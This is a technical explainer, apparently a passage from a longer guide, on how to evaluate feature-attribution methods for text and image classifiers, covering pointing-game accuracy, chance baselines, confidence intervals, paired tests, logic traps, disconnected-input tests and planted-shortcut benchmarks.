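A version of LIMSSE had the highest accuracy in eight of the ten combinations of network and hybrid collection. The exceptions were the LSTM on Yelp, where DeepLIFT led by one point, and the CNN on Yelp, where a version of integrated gradients reached 96%. LIMSSE does much worse if it uses only the network's predicted class for each run, because it then treats a mild complaint and a furious one alike.

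LRP and DeepLIFT rarely came first on the hybrids, but Poerner and colleagues call them the most consistent methods. Each was within five points of the best method in 23 of the 27 combinations of network and test. The main version of LIMSSE was that close in all 15 combinations from the other tests but in only one of the 12 from the agreement test.

A method's accuracy can depend a lot on the network. On newsgroup hybrids, the gradient norm reached 79% on the CNN but 25% on the LSTM, where a random word got 22%. Gradient times input also did badly on the LSTM. Poerner and colleagues had suspected that flat regions were the cause, which integrated gradients should handle, but integration raised the accuracy on newsgroup hybrids only from 59% to 60%. They suggest that their average over 50 points between the baseline and the text may have been too coarse. LRP got 79% on the LSTM.

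Methods that remove or blank one word scored 61% on the Yelp CNN, below the chance level of 66%. This resembles the behavior of the capped toy classifier, where deleting one piece of evidence makes no difference if enough remains. Removing runs of up to seven words raised the accuracy to 70%.

Accuracy also depended on whether a method explained a class's score or its probability, so this choice can affect how two methods compare. On the Yelp CNN, gradient times input got 86% with the score and 95% with the probability. On the newsgroup CNN, it got 89% with the score and 81% with the probability. Poerner and colleagues think that training does little to make a two-class network keep its classes separate. The network can express "positive" partly by lowering the negative score, which an explanation of the positive score alone misses. They suspect that this also lowered the accuracy of LRP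 and DeepLIFT on some Yelp networks.

### Other targets change the ranking

LIMSSE's lead disappears in the agreement test. Its top word is the subject in only 62 to 67% of cases, while LRP reaches 86 to 91%. The rule "always choose the word just before the verb" is a better comparison for LIMSSE than the random baseline of 27%. It finds the subject in 66 to 67% of cases without using the network, because English subjects so often stand next to their verbs. Like pointing to the centre of the photograph in the image game, this rule shows that random pointing may be too weak a baseline.

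The likely cause is LIMSSE's short samples, as in the earlier example with "editor". In a text that includes "detailed information about the return of the christian religion to the islands", the subject is "information", but LIMSSE highlights any singular noun.

When the network predicts the wrong number, LIMSSE's accuracy is much closer to LRP's, and on the LSTM it is higher, at 55% compared with 52%. Wrong predictions may often come from a misleading noun, which LIMSSE would be well suited to finding because it looks for such nouns in isolation.

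Averages over many sentences also hide differences between sentence types. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) reports that the subject had the largest score in 65% of simple sentences, but in only 16% of sentences where a clause with its own subject came between the subject and the verb, as in "the author that the guards like [laughs]". The other noun ("guards" in this example) had the largest score in 22% of those sentences. Two earlier language models had predicted the verb correctly in only 50% and 52% of such sentences, which is about chance level. If the newer network had the same difficulty, a low pointing-game accuracy could correctly indicate that it did not use the subject.

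Cell decomposition's accuracy can depend heavily on the width of the target. This method follows a recurrent network's memory from word to word and credits each word with how much it changes the memory's contribution to the final class score. On the QGRU, it scored 79% on newsgroup hybrids but only 36% on the posts with human marks. After correction for chance, the score still fell from 0.74 to 0.30. Poerner and colleagues explain that each step of a quasi-recurrent network's memory already mixes several words, so the method can credit a neighbour of the word that mattered. In a hybrid, that neighbour usually belongs to the same sentence and still counts as a hit, but it is usually a miss when the target is a list of individual words. On the ordinary LSTM, which does not mix words in this way, accuracy fell only from 77% to 72%.

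The words people marked did not always match the texts exactly. For example, one list contained "rays" while the post contained only "x-rays". Poerner and colleagues therefore accepted a word if it formed the beginning or end of a listed word. Taken literally, this rule also accepts "in" when the list contains "infection". The random baseline benefits from the same accidental matches, which is another reason to compare accuracies with it.

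### How precise the accuracies are

An accuracy measured on a sample of texts would be slightly different on another sample. For hits and misses, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

SE = √(a(1 − a) / n),

where a is the accuracy and n the number of texts. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

An accuracy of 94% on 7,550 Yelp hybrids has a standard error of 0.27 percentage points and a margin of error of about ±0.5 points. An accuracy of 85% on 140 human-marked posts has a standard error of 3.0 points and a margin of error of about ±6 points. A difference of two points is therefore probably real on Yelp but could easily be due to chance on the human-marked posts.

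The usual interval is also less reliable for small samples. In simulations with 100 cases, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an alternative formula for proportions. These differ most from the usual interval when accuracy is near 0 or 100%. On the human marks, one version of the gradient norm scored 1% on the QLSTM, which is one or two hits. For one hit in 140, the usual interval runs from −0.7 to 2.1%, which includes impossible negative accuracies, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.1 to 3.9%.

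Both calculations assume that the cases are independent, which is not true if several questions concern the same paragraph, or if one photograph yields a case for the dog and another for the bicycle. Miller recommends grouping related cases into clusters and adjusting the standard error for the correlation within them. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, this adjustment tripled the standard error. The problem should be smaller for the 2018 hybrids because each sentence appears only once, although sentences from one review can appear in several hybrids.

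These intervals don't account for variation between networks. The agreement test had about 1.4 million sentences with correct predictions, so its standard errors are a few hundredths of a percentage point. But Poerner and colleagues report only one network of each design for each task, and training the same design again could change an accuracy by much more than that. The reason to prefer LRP to LIMSSE in this test is that the gap between them is large and appears on all four networks.

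### Comparing methods on the same texts

Two methods tested on the same texts tend to succeed and fail together, since some texts are easy for both. A paired test uses this by looking only at the texts on which they differ. McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard choice for comparing classifiers, works equally well for hits and misses. If b texts are hits only for method A and c texts are hits only for method B, the test calculates

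χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose A scores 120 hits on 140 posts (86%) and B scores 111 (79%). Treating these as separate samples gives p = 0.16, which is weak evidence of a difference. The result of a paired test depends on how many posts both A and B hit, as two made-up cases show.

| Case | Both hit | Only A hits | Only B hits | Both miss | χ² | p |
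|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The methods mostly fail on the same posts | 108 | 12 | 3 | 17 | 5.4 | 0.02 |
| The methods fail on different posts | 91 | 29 | 20 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.20 |

The accuracies are identical in both cases, but only the first gives good evidence that A is better. Readers cannot tell the two cases apart from accuracies alone, so they cannot run a paired test on Poerner and colleagues' published table. When there are few disagreements, as in the first case, the "mid-p" version of McNemar's test is a good option. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found that it performs well in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, and here it also gives p = 0.02.

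Even with pairing, a very small test can reliably detect only large differences. Card and colleagues estimated that on a benchmark with 147 items, a new model would have to beat the best existing one by about 5.3 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They also warned that when a small test does find a significant difference, the measured difference tends to be larger than the true one.

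LIME and LIMSSE draw random samples, so a second run may give a different top word, while LRP gives the same result every time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes a similar problem with language models, which can answer the same question differently on each attempt. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the difference between two typical models had to be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, and about 8 in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. Repeating a random attribution method and averaging its hits on each text should also help, though the gain depends on how much its top word varies.

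Comparing many methods also makes false positives more likely. The 20 methods and variants in the 2018 study form 190 pairs. Even if all 20 were equally good, nine or ten pairs on average would differ significantly at the 5% level. Researchers should therefore use a stricter threshold, or confirm the result on new texts, before naming a best method.

### Reporting checklist

1. Describe the texts, including the number of classes, the number and length of fragments, and any filters. Give the number of texts scored and the number discarded for each model.
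2. Name the model, its accuracy on ordinary texts and the number of training runs.
3. State whether the method explains a class score, a probability or a difference between scores. List its baseline, sample size and random seeds, along with the rules for signs, split words, special tokens and ties.
4. Calculate chance from the marked share of each text, using the same texts and predictions as the test. Add a simple positional rule, such as the last word, if the evidence tends to occur in one place.
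5. Give the raw accuracy, the chance level and the corrected score together.
6. Add a confidence interval, with a Wilson or Bayesian interval for small samples. If cases are related, use clustered errors and give the number of clusters.
7. For each important comparison, report the paired difference and the number of texts on which only one method scored a hit. Publishing the hits and misses for every text lets others run their own comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, works from this kind of item-by-item table.
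8. Report results for each model and type of text before averaging them.
9. Include the attribution share if people will look at the whole heat map. For AttnLRP on Llama 3.2 1B, Arras and colleagues found the subject among the top two tokens in 88% of cases, but only 39% of the positive attribution was on the subject.

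## Checking whether the classifier used the marked words

Chance levels and confidence intervals help a tester judge how reliably a method finds the marked words, but not whether the classifier used those words. The marks come from the data, for instance from a star rating, the name of a newsgroup or a parser, while a faithful explanation describes the model. In the hybrid-document test, the model affects the marks only through the class it predicts.

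*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth" for an explanation. It can mean the features responsible for the label in the process that produced the data, or the features that influence the model's output, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. Tests of faithfulness need the second kind, but document labels supply the first. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) raises the same problem with image tests that compare heat maps with object locations, because the marks depend only on the input and its label, while the correct explanation also depends on the model.

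Explanations of the data can also be useful. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version of Shapley values depends on the application. They studied credit risk and biological discovery, and a different version worked better in each. Someone who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan needs an explanation of that model. A biologist may care more about which genes matter than about how one model uses them.

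### How labels and model reliance differ

Poerner and colleagues allow for neutral sentences and complaints in a positive review. Neutral sentences only lead to more lucky hits, but a complaint can also cause a correct explanation to be scored as a miss. If the classifier outputs "negative" mainly because of the complaint, a faithful method will point to the complaint, which is labeled "positive" because the review is.

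Accidental cues cause a similar problem. The surname "Kolstad" is a likely cue for electronics, because 11 of its 13 appearances are in electronics posts. Suppose one of the other two is in a motorcycle post, and the sentence containing it ends up in a hybrid. If the name makes the network choose electronics, a faithful method will point to the name and score a miss, because the sentence came from a motorcycle post.

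A fragment can also be good evidence for a class other than its label. A network could reasonably treat a motorcyclist's question about a faulty voltage regulator as evidence for electronics, and most readers would agree. The question is labeled "motorcycles" only because of where the writer posted it.

Some words matter only in combination. For example, a network might recognise medical posts by the words "radiation" and "dose" together, though neither has any effect alone. Shapley values then give the two words equal scores, so the top word depends on how the tester breaks ties. This doesn't matter if both words are in the same medical sentence. But in a hybrid, "radiation" might come from a post about space and "dose" from a medical one, so an arbitrary tie-break would decide whether a faithful method scores a hit or a miss. *Position* (2024) lists this among the weaknesses of comparing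 explanations with a fixed answer, since some decisions have several equally valid explanations.

### How a keyword list can beat a perfect method

Suppose there are 1,000 hybrids, everyone agrees on how to measure a word's influence, and the model's most influential word lies in a marked fragment in 850 of the hybrids. A perfectly faithful method picks the most influential word in all 1,000, so it scores 85%.

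A keyword finder can choose words without examining the model. It uses counts of how often each word occurs in the training documents of each class. If the classifier assigns a hybrid to medicine, the keyword finder picks the word in it that is most typical of medical posts. Like every method in the test, it needs the predicted class, but it has no information about how the classifier reached that prediction. It could still easily score higher than the faithful method, say 95%, because the marks and the word counts come from the same kind of label.

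The keyword finder's 95% score is compatible with it being wrong about the model's top word in anywhere from 100 to all 1,000 hybrids. The model's top word is outside the marked fragments in 150 hybrids, and the keyword finder's choice is outside them in 50, so the two must differ in at least 100. They could differ in all 1,000 because a marked fragment contains many words and the keyword finder might always pick the wrong one.

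A formula shows how the score depends on faithfulness:

accuracy = q × r + (1 − q) × m.

Here q is how often the method identifies the model's most influential word, r is how often that word is in marked text, and m is how often the method's wrong answers are in marked text. The formula assumes that the method is equally likely to be right whether or not the most influential word is marked. With r = 0.85 and m = 0.95, the score falls as the method becomes more faithful, from 95% for a method that is never right to 90% for one that is right half the time and 85% for one that is always right.

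The image game has the same weakness. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, point out that an edge detector would score well, although it has nothing to do with the model. For hybrids, Poerner and colleagues used only a random word as a baseline. A keyword finder would be a harder baseline to beat and is very easy to build. If an attribution method scores about the same as the keyword finder, its accuracy is little evidence that it reveals anything about the model.

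### When comparisons between methods remain valid

The formula also shows when Poerner and colleagues are right that imperfect marks leave comparisons between methods valid. Suppose two methods, A and B, explain the same model on the same texts, and their wrong answers are equally likely to land in marked text. The difference between their accuracies is then

(q_A − q_B) × (r − m).

The more faithful method scores higher as long as r is larger than m. If wrong answers are no better than random words, m is about 0.20 on the newsgroup hybrids and about 0.69 on the Yelp hybrids. With r = 0.85, a method that is right about the model 10 percentage points more often gains 6.5 points of accuracy on the newsgroup hybrids but only 1.6 on the Yelp hybrids. The Yelp gap could disappear in a small sample.

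The defence fails if wrong answers land in marked text more often than the model's own top words do, as with the keyword finder. It can also fail if errors in the marks help one method more than another. Suppose method A is right about the model in 90% of texts and method B in 80%. When A is wrong, its top word could be anywhere and is in marked text half the time. B's wrong answers are usually close to the right word or typical of the class, so 80% of them are in marked text. If the model's own top word is in marked text 85% of the time (r = 0.85), A scores 81.5% and B scores 84%, even though B is less faithful to the model.

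Attribution methods differ in the kinds of errors they make. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, compared six methods on a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Among the four highest-ranked tokens in each text, about 10% were punctuation for integrated gradients and gradient times input, but this was not true of methods such as LIME. Nearly every text has two sentences that each end in a full stop, whatever the right answer, so the model has little reason to rely on punctuation. Kamp and colleagues therefore attribute the preference to the methods, which may find the right part of a sentence but miss the exact word.

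The hybrid test counts a full stop in a matching sentence as a hit, so marking whole fragments helps methods that make this kind of error, as it probably helped cell decomposition. Narrow marks can introduce the opposite bias. Kamp and colleagues found that methods that tended to select similar types of word to people also agreed more with human marks. Such methods have an advantage on human marks whether or not the model relies on those types of word.

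### The same accuracy with a score of 100% or zero

Wang and Wang constructed an extreme case by training a sparse linear classifier, with most of its weights set to zero, to recognise handwritten digits. They put a box round each digit to mark the evidence. In a linear model, each pixel contributes its value times its weight to a class score, so these products are a faithful explanation by definition. The highest-scoring pixel was inside the box for every image, giving a pointing-game accuracy of 100%.

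They then changed the weight of the pixel in the top left corner so that it became the largest contribution to every class score. This raised all the class scores by the same amount, so the predictions did not change and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The pointing-game accuracy fell to 0%. The explanation was exact both times, so the fall is not evidence that the explanation got worse.

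This example works only when the method explains a class score. The corner pixel raises every class score equally, so it would get zero attribution in an explanation of a class probability or of the difference between two class scores. It is debatable whether the altered model "used" the pixel, because the pixel could never change a decision.

Another of their experiments doesn't have this weakness. An adversarial attack changes an image in many tiny steps until a network misclassifies it. Wang and Wang did the reverse, changing images until networks with random, untrained weights classified them correctly. An untrained VGG-16, a standard image network, got only 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right, but 99.96% of the altered ones. A trained VGG-16 got 72.2% of the ordinary pictures right. People cannot see the changes, so an altered picture of a dog looks ordinary to them. The untrained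 network labels it "dog" because of the added pattern, without having learned anything about dogs. A tester who saw the dog and the correct label would have no reason to suspect this, and might count a faithful heat map as a miss.

Either the model or a faulty attribution method can produce a mismatch between an explanation and prior knowledge. Wang and Wang conclude that a mismatch should count against the model, not the explanation. That holds in their linear example because they knew the explanation was exact, but it doesn't hold in general.

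### Logic traps

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, criticise three common ways of evaluating attribution methods. They object to comparison with human marks, the one closest to the pointing game, because a network need not reach its decisions as people do. They trained a BERT model on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of text, and it answered 65.7% correctly. When they deleted the questions and left only the passages and the answer options, the model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, and its confidence usually fell by less than 0.1. A person would mark the question as important, so a faithful explanation of this model could disagree with human marks.

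The result shows only that the model often didn't need the question, and it may still have used the question when it was there. Some answers would also stay the same by chance. With four options, a model that guessed at random without the question would repeat its earlier answer a quarter of the time.

Ju and colleagues see some value in human marks. They argue that because many attribution methods work without human annotations, a match with those annotations can be seen as coming from the model's reasoning. The edge detector is a counterexample, because it can match the marks on a photograph without using a model.

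A natural alternative is to change the text and measure how the output changes. Ju and colleagues argue that this leads to a second trap, because such a test is itself an attribution method. A test that deletes one word and records the fall in probability is the same as word removal, so it measures how closely other methods agree with word removal. They compared three methods on film reviews: leave-one-out, which is ordinary word removal; Marg, which replaces a word with likely alternatives; and HEDGE, which scores a span of text by replacing all the other words with a padding token. They scored each method by the average fall in the probability of the predicted class when the test altered the method's top-ranked words, with a larger fall counting as better. When the test deleted words, leave-one-out scored 0.541 and Marg 0.477. When it replaced them with likely alternatives, Marg scored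 0.391 and leave-one-out 0.378. HEDGE came last in both tests, but first in a version that used padding.

The third trap is in tests that change a few words without changing the prediction and expect the attribution to stay the same. If the attribution changes, the method may be unreliable, or the model may have switched to other evidence. To show that models do switch, Ju and colleagues built a sentiment classifier in two stages. The first stage selected about 20% of the words, and the second made a prediction from those words alone, so it was always clear which words the prediction was based on. They then replaced up to 10% of the words in each review with synonyms, searching for versions with the same prediction but a different selection. For 31.8% of the reviews, they found a version whose selection shared no words with the original selection.

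The same could happen when a tester joins sentences that the classifier labelled correctly on their own. The experiment does not show how often it would, because Ju and colleagues searched for the worst cases. They suggest using models that resist adversarial changes and leaving out predictions with low confidence. A tester could easily check confidence on the joined text as well as on the separate sentences.

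Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Ju and colleagues. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, discuss the same overlap between tests and methods but reach a more constructive conclusion. They suggest that if a test score measures the quality of an explanation, researchers could search directly for the explanation with the best score. They did this for two tests based on altering the input and got strong results. In their view, a test can also define what an explanation is.

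This idea exposes the pointing game's weakness. Any word from a fragment with the right label gets the best score, and a good topic detector can find one with no access to the model beyond its prediction. Doing well on a deletion test at least requires finding out how the model responds to altered texts.

### Three possible causes of a low score

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) uses "blame problem" to mean the difficulty of telling a faulty explanation from a faulty model. In the pointing game, the marks can also cause a miss.

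*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* seems to contain examples of all three. In the agreement test, Poerner and colleagues judged attribution methods by whether they found the subject, assuming that a network with the right answer had used it. Yiding Hao instead assumed that LRP was reliable, and judged a language model by whether LRP gave the subject the highest score. The table shows four of the ten sentence types, with the verb to be predicted in brackets. The last column is one divided by the number of words before the verb.

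| Example | Correct verb form | Subject ranked first | Random word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators [laugh] | 100% | 65% | 50% |
| The mechanic said the manager [laughs] | 96% | 55% | 20% |
| The officers that the parents hate [laugh] | 69% | 16% | 17% |
| The farmers smile and [swim] | 99% | 25% | 25% |

Much of the fall from 65% to 16% comes from sentence length. A random word is the subject half the time in the first type but only one time in six in the third. Corrected for chance, the score falls from 0.30 to about zero. On the same scale, the sentences about the mechanic and the manager score 0.44, higher than the simple sentences.

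For sentences like the one about the officers and the parents, the model probably caused the low pointing-game accuracy. It chose the right verb form only 69% of the time, and 57% when "that" was omitted, while guessing would give 50%. "Parents" and "hate" received high scores, and both indicate the number of the wrong noun. Hao concludes that the model cannot handle this construction and that its small advantage over guessing comes from a spurious cue. If so, the low pointing-game accuracy correctly reflects how the model works, and a method that always pointed to "officers" would be misleading.

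The sentences about the farmers have a similarly low score, but the model gets 99% of them right. "Smile" is already plural, and two verbs joined by "and" normally have the same subject, so the model can copy the number from the first verb. LRP gave high scores to that verb and to "and". Hao considers this a robust alternative strategy. The score is low here because only the subject is marked as a correct answer.

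The simple sentences are harder to interpret. "The" is the same before singular and plural nouns, so a model that always chooses the right verb form must get the number from the noun. Yet LRP ranked "The" above the noun in about a third of cases. LRP may have credited the wrong word. Hao suggests instead that the model uses "the" to adjust the size, and sometimes the direction, of the noun's effect. The scoring rule could also be responsible, since Hao ranked words by the absolute value of their scores, so a word could come first because it counted against the right verb form.

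Across all ten sentence types, Hao found a correlation of 0.65 between pointing-game accuracy and the percentage of correct verb forms. Without the two types that have joined verbs, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.90. This fits the idea that the marks are wrong for those two types, although some of the correlation may arise because short sentences make it easier to score well on both measures.

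### Evidence that separates the causes

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns that looking at a heat map cannot separate these causes. More benchmark scores of the same kind cannot separate them either. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) concludes from experiments with chest X-rays that such benchmarks mainly evaluate the combination of a model and an explanation method.

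A tester can find out whether the model is at fault by first checking its accuracy on each type of text, as Hao did, and then changing the marked evidence to see whether the output changes accordingly. In the agreement test, this means replacing "senators" with "senator". If the model still predicts a plural verb, it isn't relying on the noun's number.

The tester can replace one sentence of a hybrid at a time with a neutral one of similar length and record how far the class score falls. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure importance in much the same way, but they use synthetic data to avoid the artefacts that removing parts of a natural input can create. Hybrids partly avoid these artefacts too, because a hybrid already mixes unrelated sentences and one more doesn't make it noticeably stranger.

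The same replacements test whether the marks are a good guide to what the model used. They are a poor guide for a text if replacing an unmarked sentence lowers the class score more than replacing any marked one. The percentage of hybrids in which the most influential sentence is marked also roughly estimates the accuracy a faithful method should reach. If that percentage is 85%, an accuracy of 95% is suspicious.

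The second trap that Ju and colleagues describe applies here too, because replacing sentences is a form of removal and the result may depend on the replacement. A tester should try several neutral sentences and trust only the results that stay the same, and should also replace several sentences together in case any one of them alone is enough for the prediction.

The tester can check the attribution method by running other methods on the same model and texts. If most methods find the marked words and one does not, that method is most likely at fault. If they all fail, the problem is more likely to be in the model or the marks, although similar methods can share a flaw.

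A transparent model gives clearer evidence. Akhavan Rahnama argues that tests based on such models are the only kind that avoids the blame problem. For example, a logistic regression on word counts computes

log [p / (1 − p)] = b + Σ wᵢ × cᵢ,

where p is the probability of the class, b is a constant, cᵢ is how often word i occurs and wᵢ is its weight. The contribution of each word is simply wᵢ × cᵢ. On a set of hybrids, the tester can then calculate how often the truly most influential word is in marked text, and separately how often an attribution method finds it.

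As Akhavan Rahnama acknowledges, a method that explains a simple model correctly may still fail on a complex one. Testing on logistic regression also cannot show whether gradient times input or integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline is better for a transformer, because the two methods give identical results on logistic regression's log-odds score.

These checks can settle individual cases. Suppose a hybrid includes the sentence with "Kolstad" from the motorcycle post, the network predicts electronics, and a method ranks the name first. The tester replaces the name with several other surnames. If the electronics score drops sharply each time, the method was right about the network and the label was wrong. If the score barely changes, even after the tester also replaces the other evidence for electronics, the method is probably wrong. Checking thousands of hybrids this way would be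 slow, so some researchers build tests with known answers, either by planting words with a known role or by disconnecting parts of the input from a class score.

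## Building tests in which the words used are known

Disconnecting part of the input from a class score guarantees that the model did not use that part for that score. Planting words in texts can guarantee that the model did use those words, if it cannot classify certain texts correctly without them.

### Cutting the connections between pictures

In the grid pointing game, the network pools evidence from the whole grid into one score per class, so every picture can affect every score. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) gives an example with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The network classified each photograph correctly on its own, but in the grid, features of one dog influenced the score for the other's breed. A method that highlights both dogs loses points, even though it may be describing the network accurately. Filtering by confidence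 doesn't solve this, because the researchers used only pictures that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence.

Their solution is a test called DiFull, short for "fully disconnect".

1. Arrange four pictures in a 2×2 grid.
2. Pass each picture through the network's convolutional layers separately.
3. Give each picture its own classification head, the last part of the network, which turns detected features into class scores.
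4. Have the attribution method explain one head's score for the class of its own picture.
5. Calculate the attribution share of that picture.

The head for the top left picture has no connection to the other three, so any attribution outside that picture must be wrong. Blacking out the other pictures would not guarantee this, because a network can still react to the shape and position of a blank patch (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*).

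The 2022 experiments used two standard image networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, and 2,000 attributions per method. The bottom right picture was always of the same class as the top left one. This would spoil the test in GridPG, where the network could use both pictures, but in DiFull it shows whether a method merely highlights whatever is typical of the class.

When gradient-based methods were used to explain the whole network in GridPG, positive attribution was nearly as likely to fall outside the right picture as inside it. In DiFull they were almost perfect, but only because the gradient is exactly zero wherever there is no connection. Gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply by that zero, so they cannot give any attribution to a disconnected picture. Occlusion, the image equivalent of word removal, also did well, because covering a disconnected picture cannot change the score.

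Grad-CAM, applied as usual to the last convolutional layer, did worse in DiFull than in GridPG. It gives each feature map a single weight, based on the average gradient over all positions, and adds the weighted maps together. If a feature map responds to butterflies, it responds to both butterflies in the grid, and a single weight cannot remove only one of them. Grad-CAM therefore highlighted both copies, although only one had affected the score. Layer-CAM, a variant without this averaging, did not have the problem.

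RISE hides random parts of the image and averages the resulting scores. It did poorly in both tests because it gives a disconnected pixel credit whenever that pixel is visible together with the pixels that matter. LRP could outperform every other method in the 2023 experiments, but only with carefully chosen rules for passing relevance between layers.

A less strict version, DiPart, keeps the separate heads but runs the convolutional layers on the whole grid, so detectors near a border can pick up a little of the neighbouring picture. This is closer to how networks normally work, and the results were very similar.

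Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot evaluate the attribution inside the right picture. A method that highlighted random pixels there, and nothing elsewhere, would score 100%. DiFull can therefore prove that a method makes a certain kind of mistake, but a high score is weak evidence that the method's heat maps are right.

### What a disconnected text test would need

Nobody seems to have published a text version of DiFull, so the following is inferred from the image design. A tester would have to block a transformer's attention between segments, restart the position numbering in each segment, and give each its own class scores. The simplest way is to run an unmodified classifier on each segment separately and treat the results as several outputs of one larger model. In SeqPG, both segments pass through the classifier together and can influence both scores.

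Suppose a text consists of two positive reviews and one negative review, and we use an attribution method to explain the "positive" score of the first positive review. Any attribution to the second positive review is an error, even if its words are enthusiastic.

Gradient-based methods and word removal would pass automatically, as they did with images. The test would be more useful for LIME and sampled Shapley values, which estimate each word's effect from a limited number of altered texts. Chance patterns in the sample can give small scores to words that have no effect, and these scores can add up in a long text. The test would also expose programming errors, such as matching scores to the wrong words.

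### Why a perfect cue is not enough

Planting evidence is the more direct approach, since it can establish which words a model does use. However, a model may ignore a planted cue even if the cue predicts the label perfectly. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of X-rays from a cancer centre that stamps the time on its images. A classifier could learn to look for the timestamp, or it could learn the medical signs. The paper also identifies this problem in an earlier benchmark that paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds. The benchmark's designers assumed that the model relied on the background, but a model trained on those pictures could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone.

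Their remedy is to weaken the original evidence by changing labels at random before adding the cue. If each label in a two-class task stays the same with probability r and flips otherwise, a model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r).

With r = 0.5, that limit is 50%, so a model that gets nearly everything right must be using the cue. A model could exceed the limit by luck on a small test set, but with 100 texts the probability of getting 65 or more right by guessing is only about 0.2%.

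Zhou and colleagues also warn that the absence of a cue can be evidence. If a planted word appears only in positive reviews, a model can recognise a negative review because the word is missing. No word in that review would then be the correct answer. Planting a different word in each class is safer.

### The protocol of Bastings and colleagues

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea into a full test for text classifiers. The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the test for debugging because human annotations alone cannot show what a model relies on.

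The researchers used film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They added artificial words, "#0" and "#1", which did not occur in the original texts, and tested three kinds of shortcut.

- **Single word:** "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
- **Word in context:** "#0" and "#1" have the same meanings, but only if another special word is also present.
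- **Ordered pair:** both words are present, and whichever comes first gives the class.

The last two imitate real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where the "3" means little without the words around it.

The protocol works as follows.

1. Copy a random text from the dataset, insert the shortcut at random positions and set the label according to the shortcut, whatever the original label was.
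2. Add enough of these texts to make the training set 20% larger. For the two-word shortcuts, also put one of the words on its own into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that the model learns that one word is not enough.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first should get nearly everything right, and the second should do no better than chance.
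5. Apply the attribution methods to the first model and check how highly they rank the planted words.

In the step 4 check, models trained on the mixed data averaged more than 99.9%, while those trained on the original data scored 50%. The planted words lowered accuracy on the original test sets by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

Precision is the share of the k highest-ranked words that were planted, where k is the number of words in the shortcut. When the shortcut is a single word, this is the same as pointing-game accuracy with that word as the marked evidence. The researchers also recorded how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find every planted word.

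The table gives the range of precision over the three datasets, in per cent. The LSTM in this test reads the text in both directions. All rows except the last give results for explanations of the class score, made with the settings named. LIME uses the model's output on 3,000 altered copies of the text, in which a token for unknown words replaces the removed words.

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair |
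|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 37–100 | 50–54 | 51–56 | 99 | 87–99 | 96–100 |
| Gradient, averaged over dimensions | 25–59 | 23–48 | 20–60 | 41 | 38–45 | 41–44 |
| Gradient times input | 100 | 35–76 | 81–92 | 29–59 | 35–58 | 31–50 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word or mask baseline | 100 | 71–87 | 71–79 | 69–99 | 50–62 | 47–71 |
| LIME | 100 | 66–85 | 66–85 | 98–100 | 59–88 | 71–78 |

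The best method depends on the model. Gradient times input always finds the single-word shortcut on the LSTM but often misses it on BERT. The gradient norm is almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it usually finds only about half of each two-word shortcut. On the toxicity data, you would have to read the top 26 words in its ranking for the LSTM, on average, to find both words of the context shortcut.

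The gradient norm's success is surprising because it was one of the worst methods on the 2018 hybrids. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry information past each layer. The difference between the tests probably matters too. A planted shortcut overrides everything else in the text, so a method can find it by looking for the largest effect, while in a hybrid the method must also account for the effect's direction. The planted test therefore supports using the gradient norm to search for shortcuts in BERT, but not to separate praise from criticism.

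### How much the settings matter

Small changes to a method can matter as much as the choice of method. Averaging the gradient over the embedding dimensions, instead of taking its length, reduced precision on BERT from nearly 100% to about 40%. This is consistent with the plain gradient's chance-level score in TextFocus.

The precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. For BERT and the single-word shortcut in IMDB reviews, precision was 59% with an all-zero baseline, 28% with the padding token and 99% with the mask token. Explaining the probability instead of the class score lowered the mask-token precision from 99% to 80%. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

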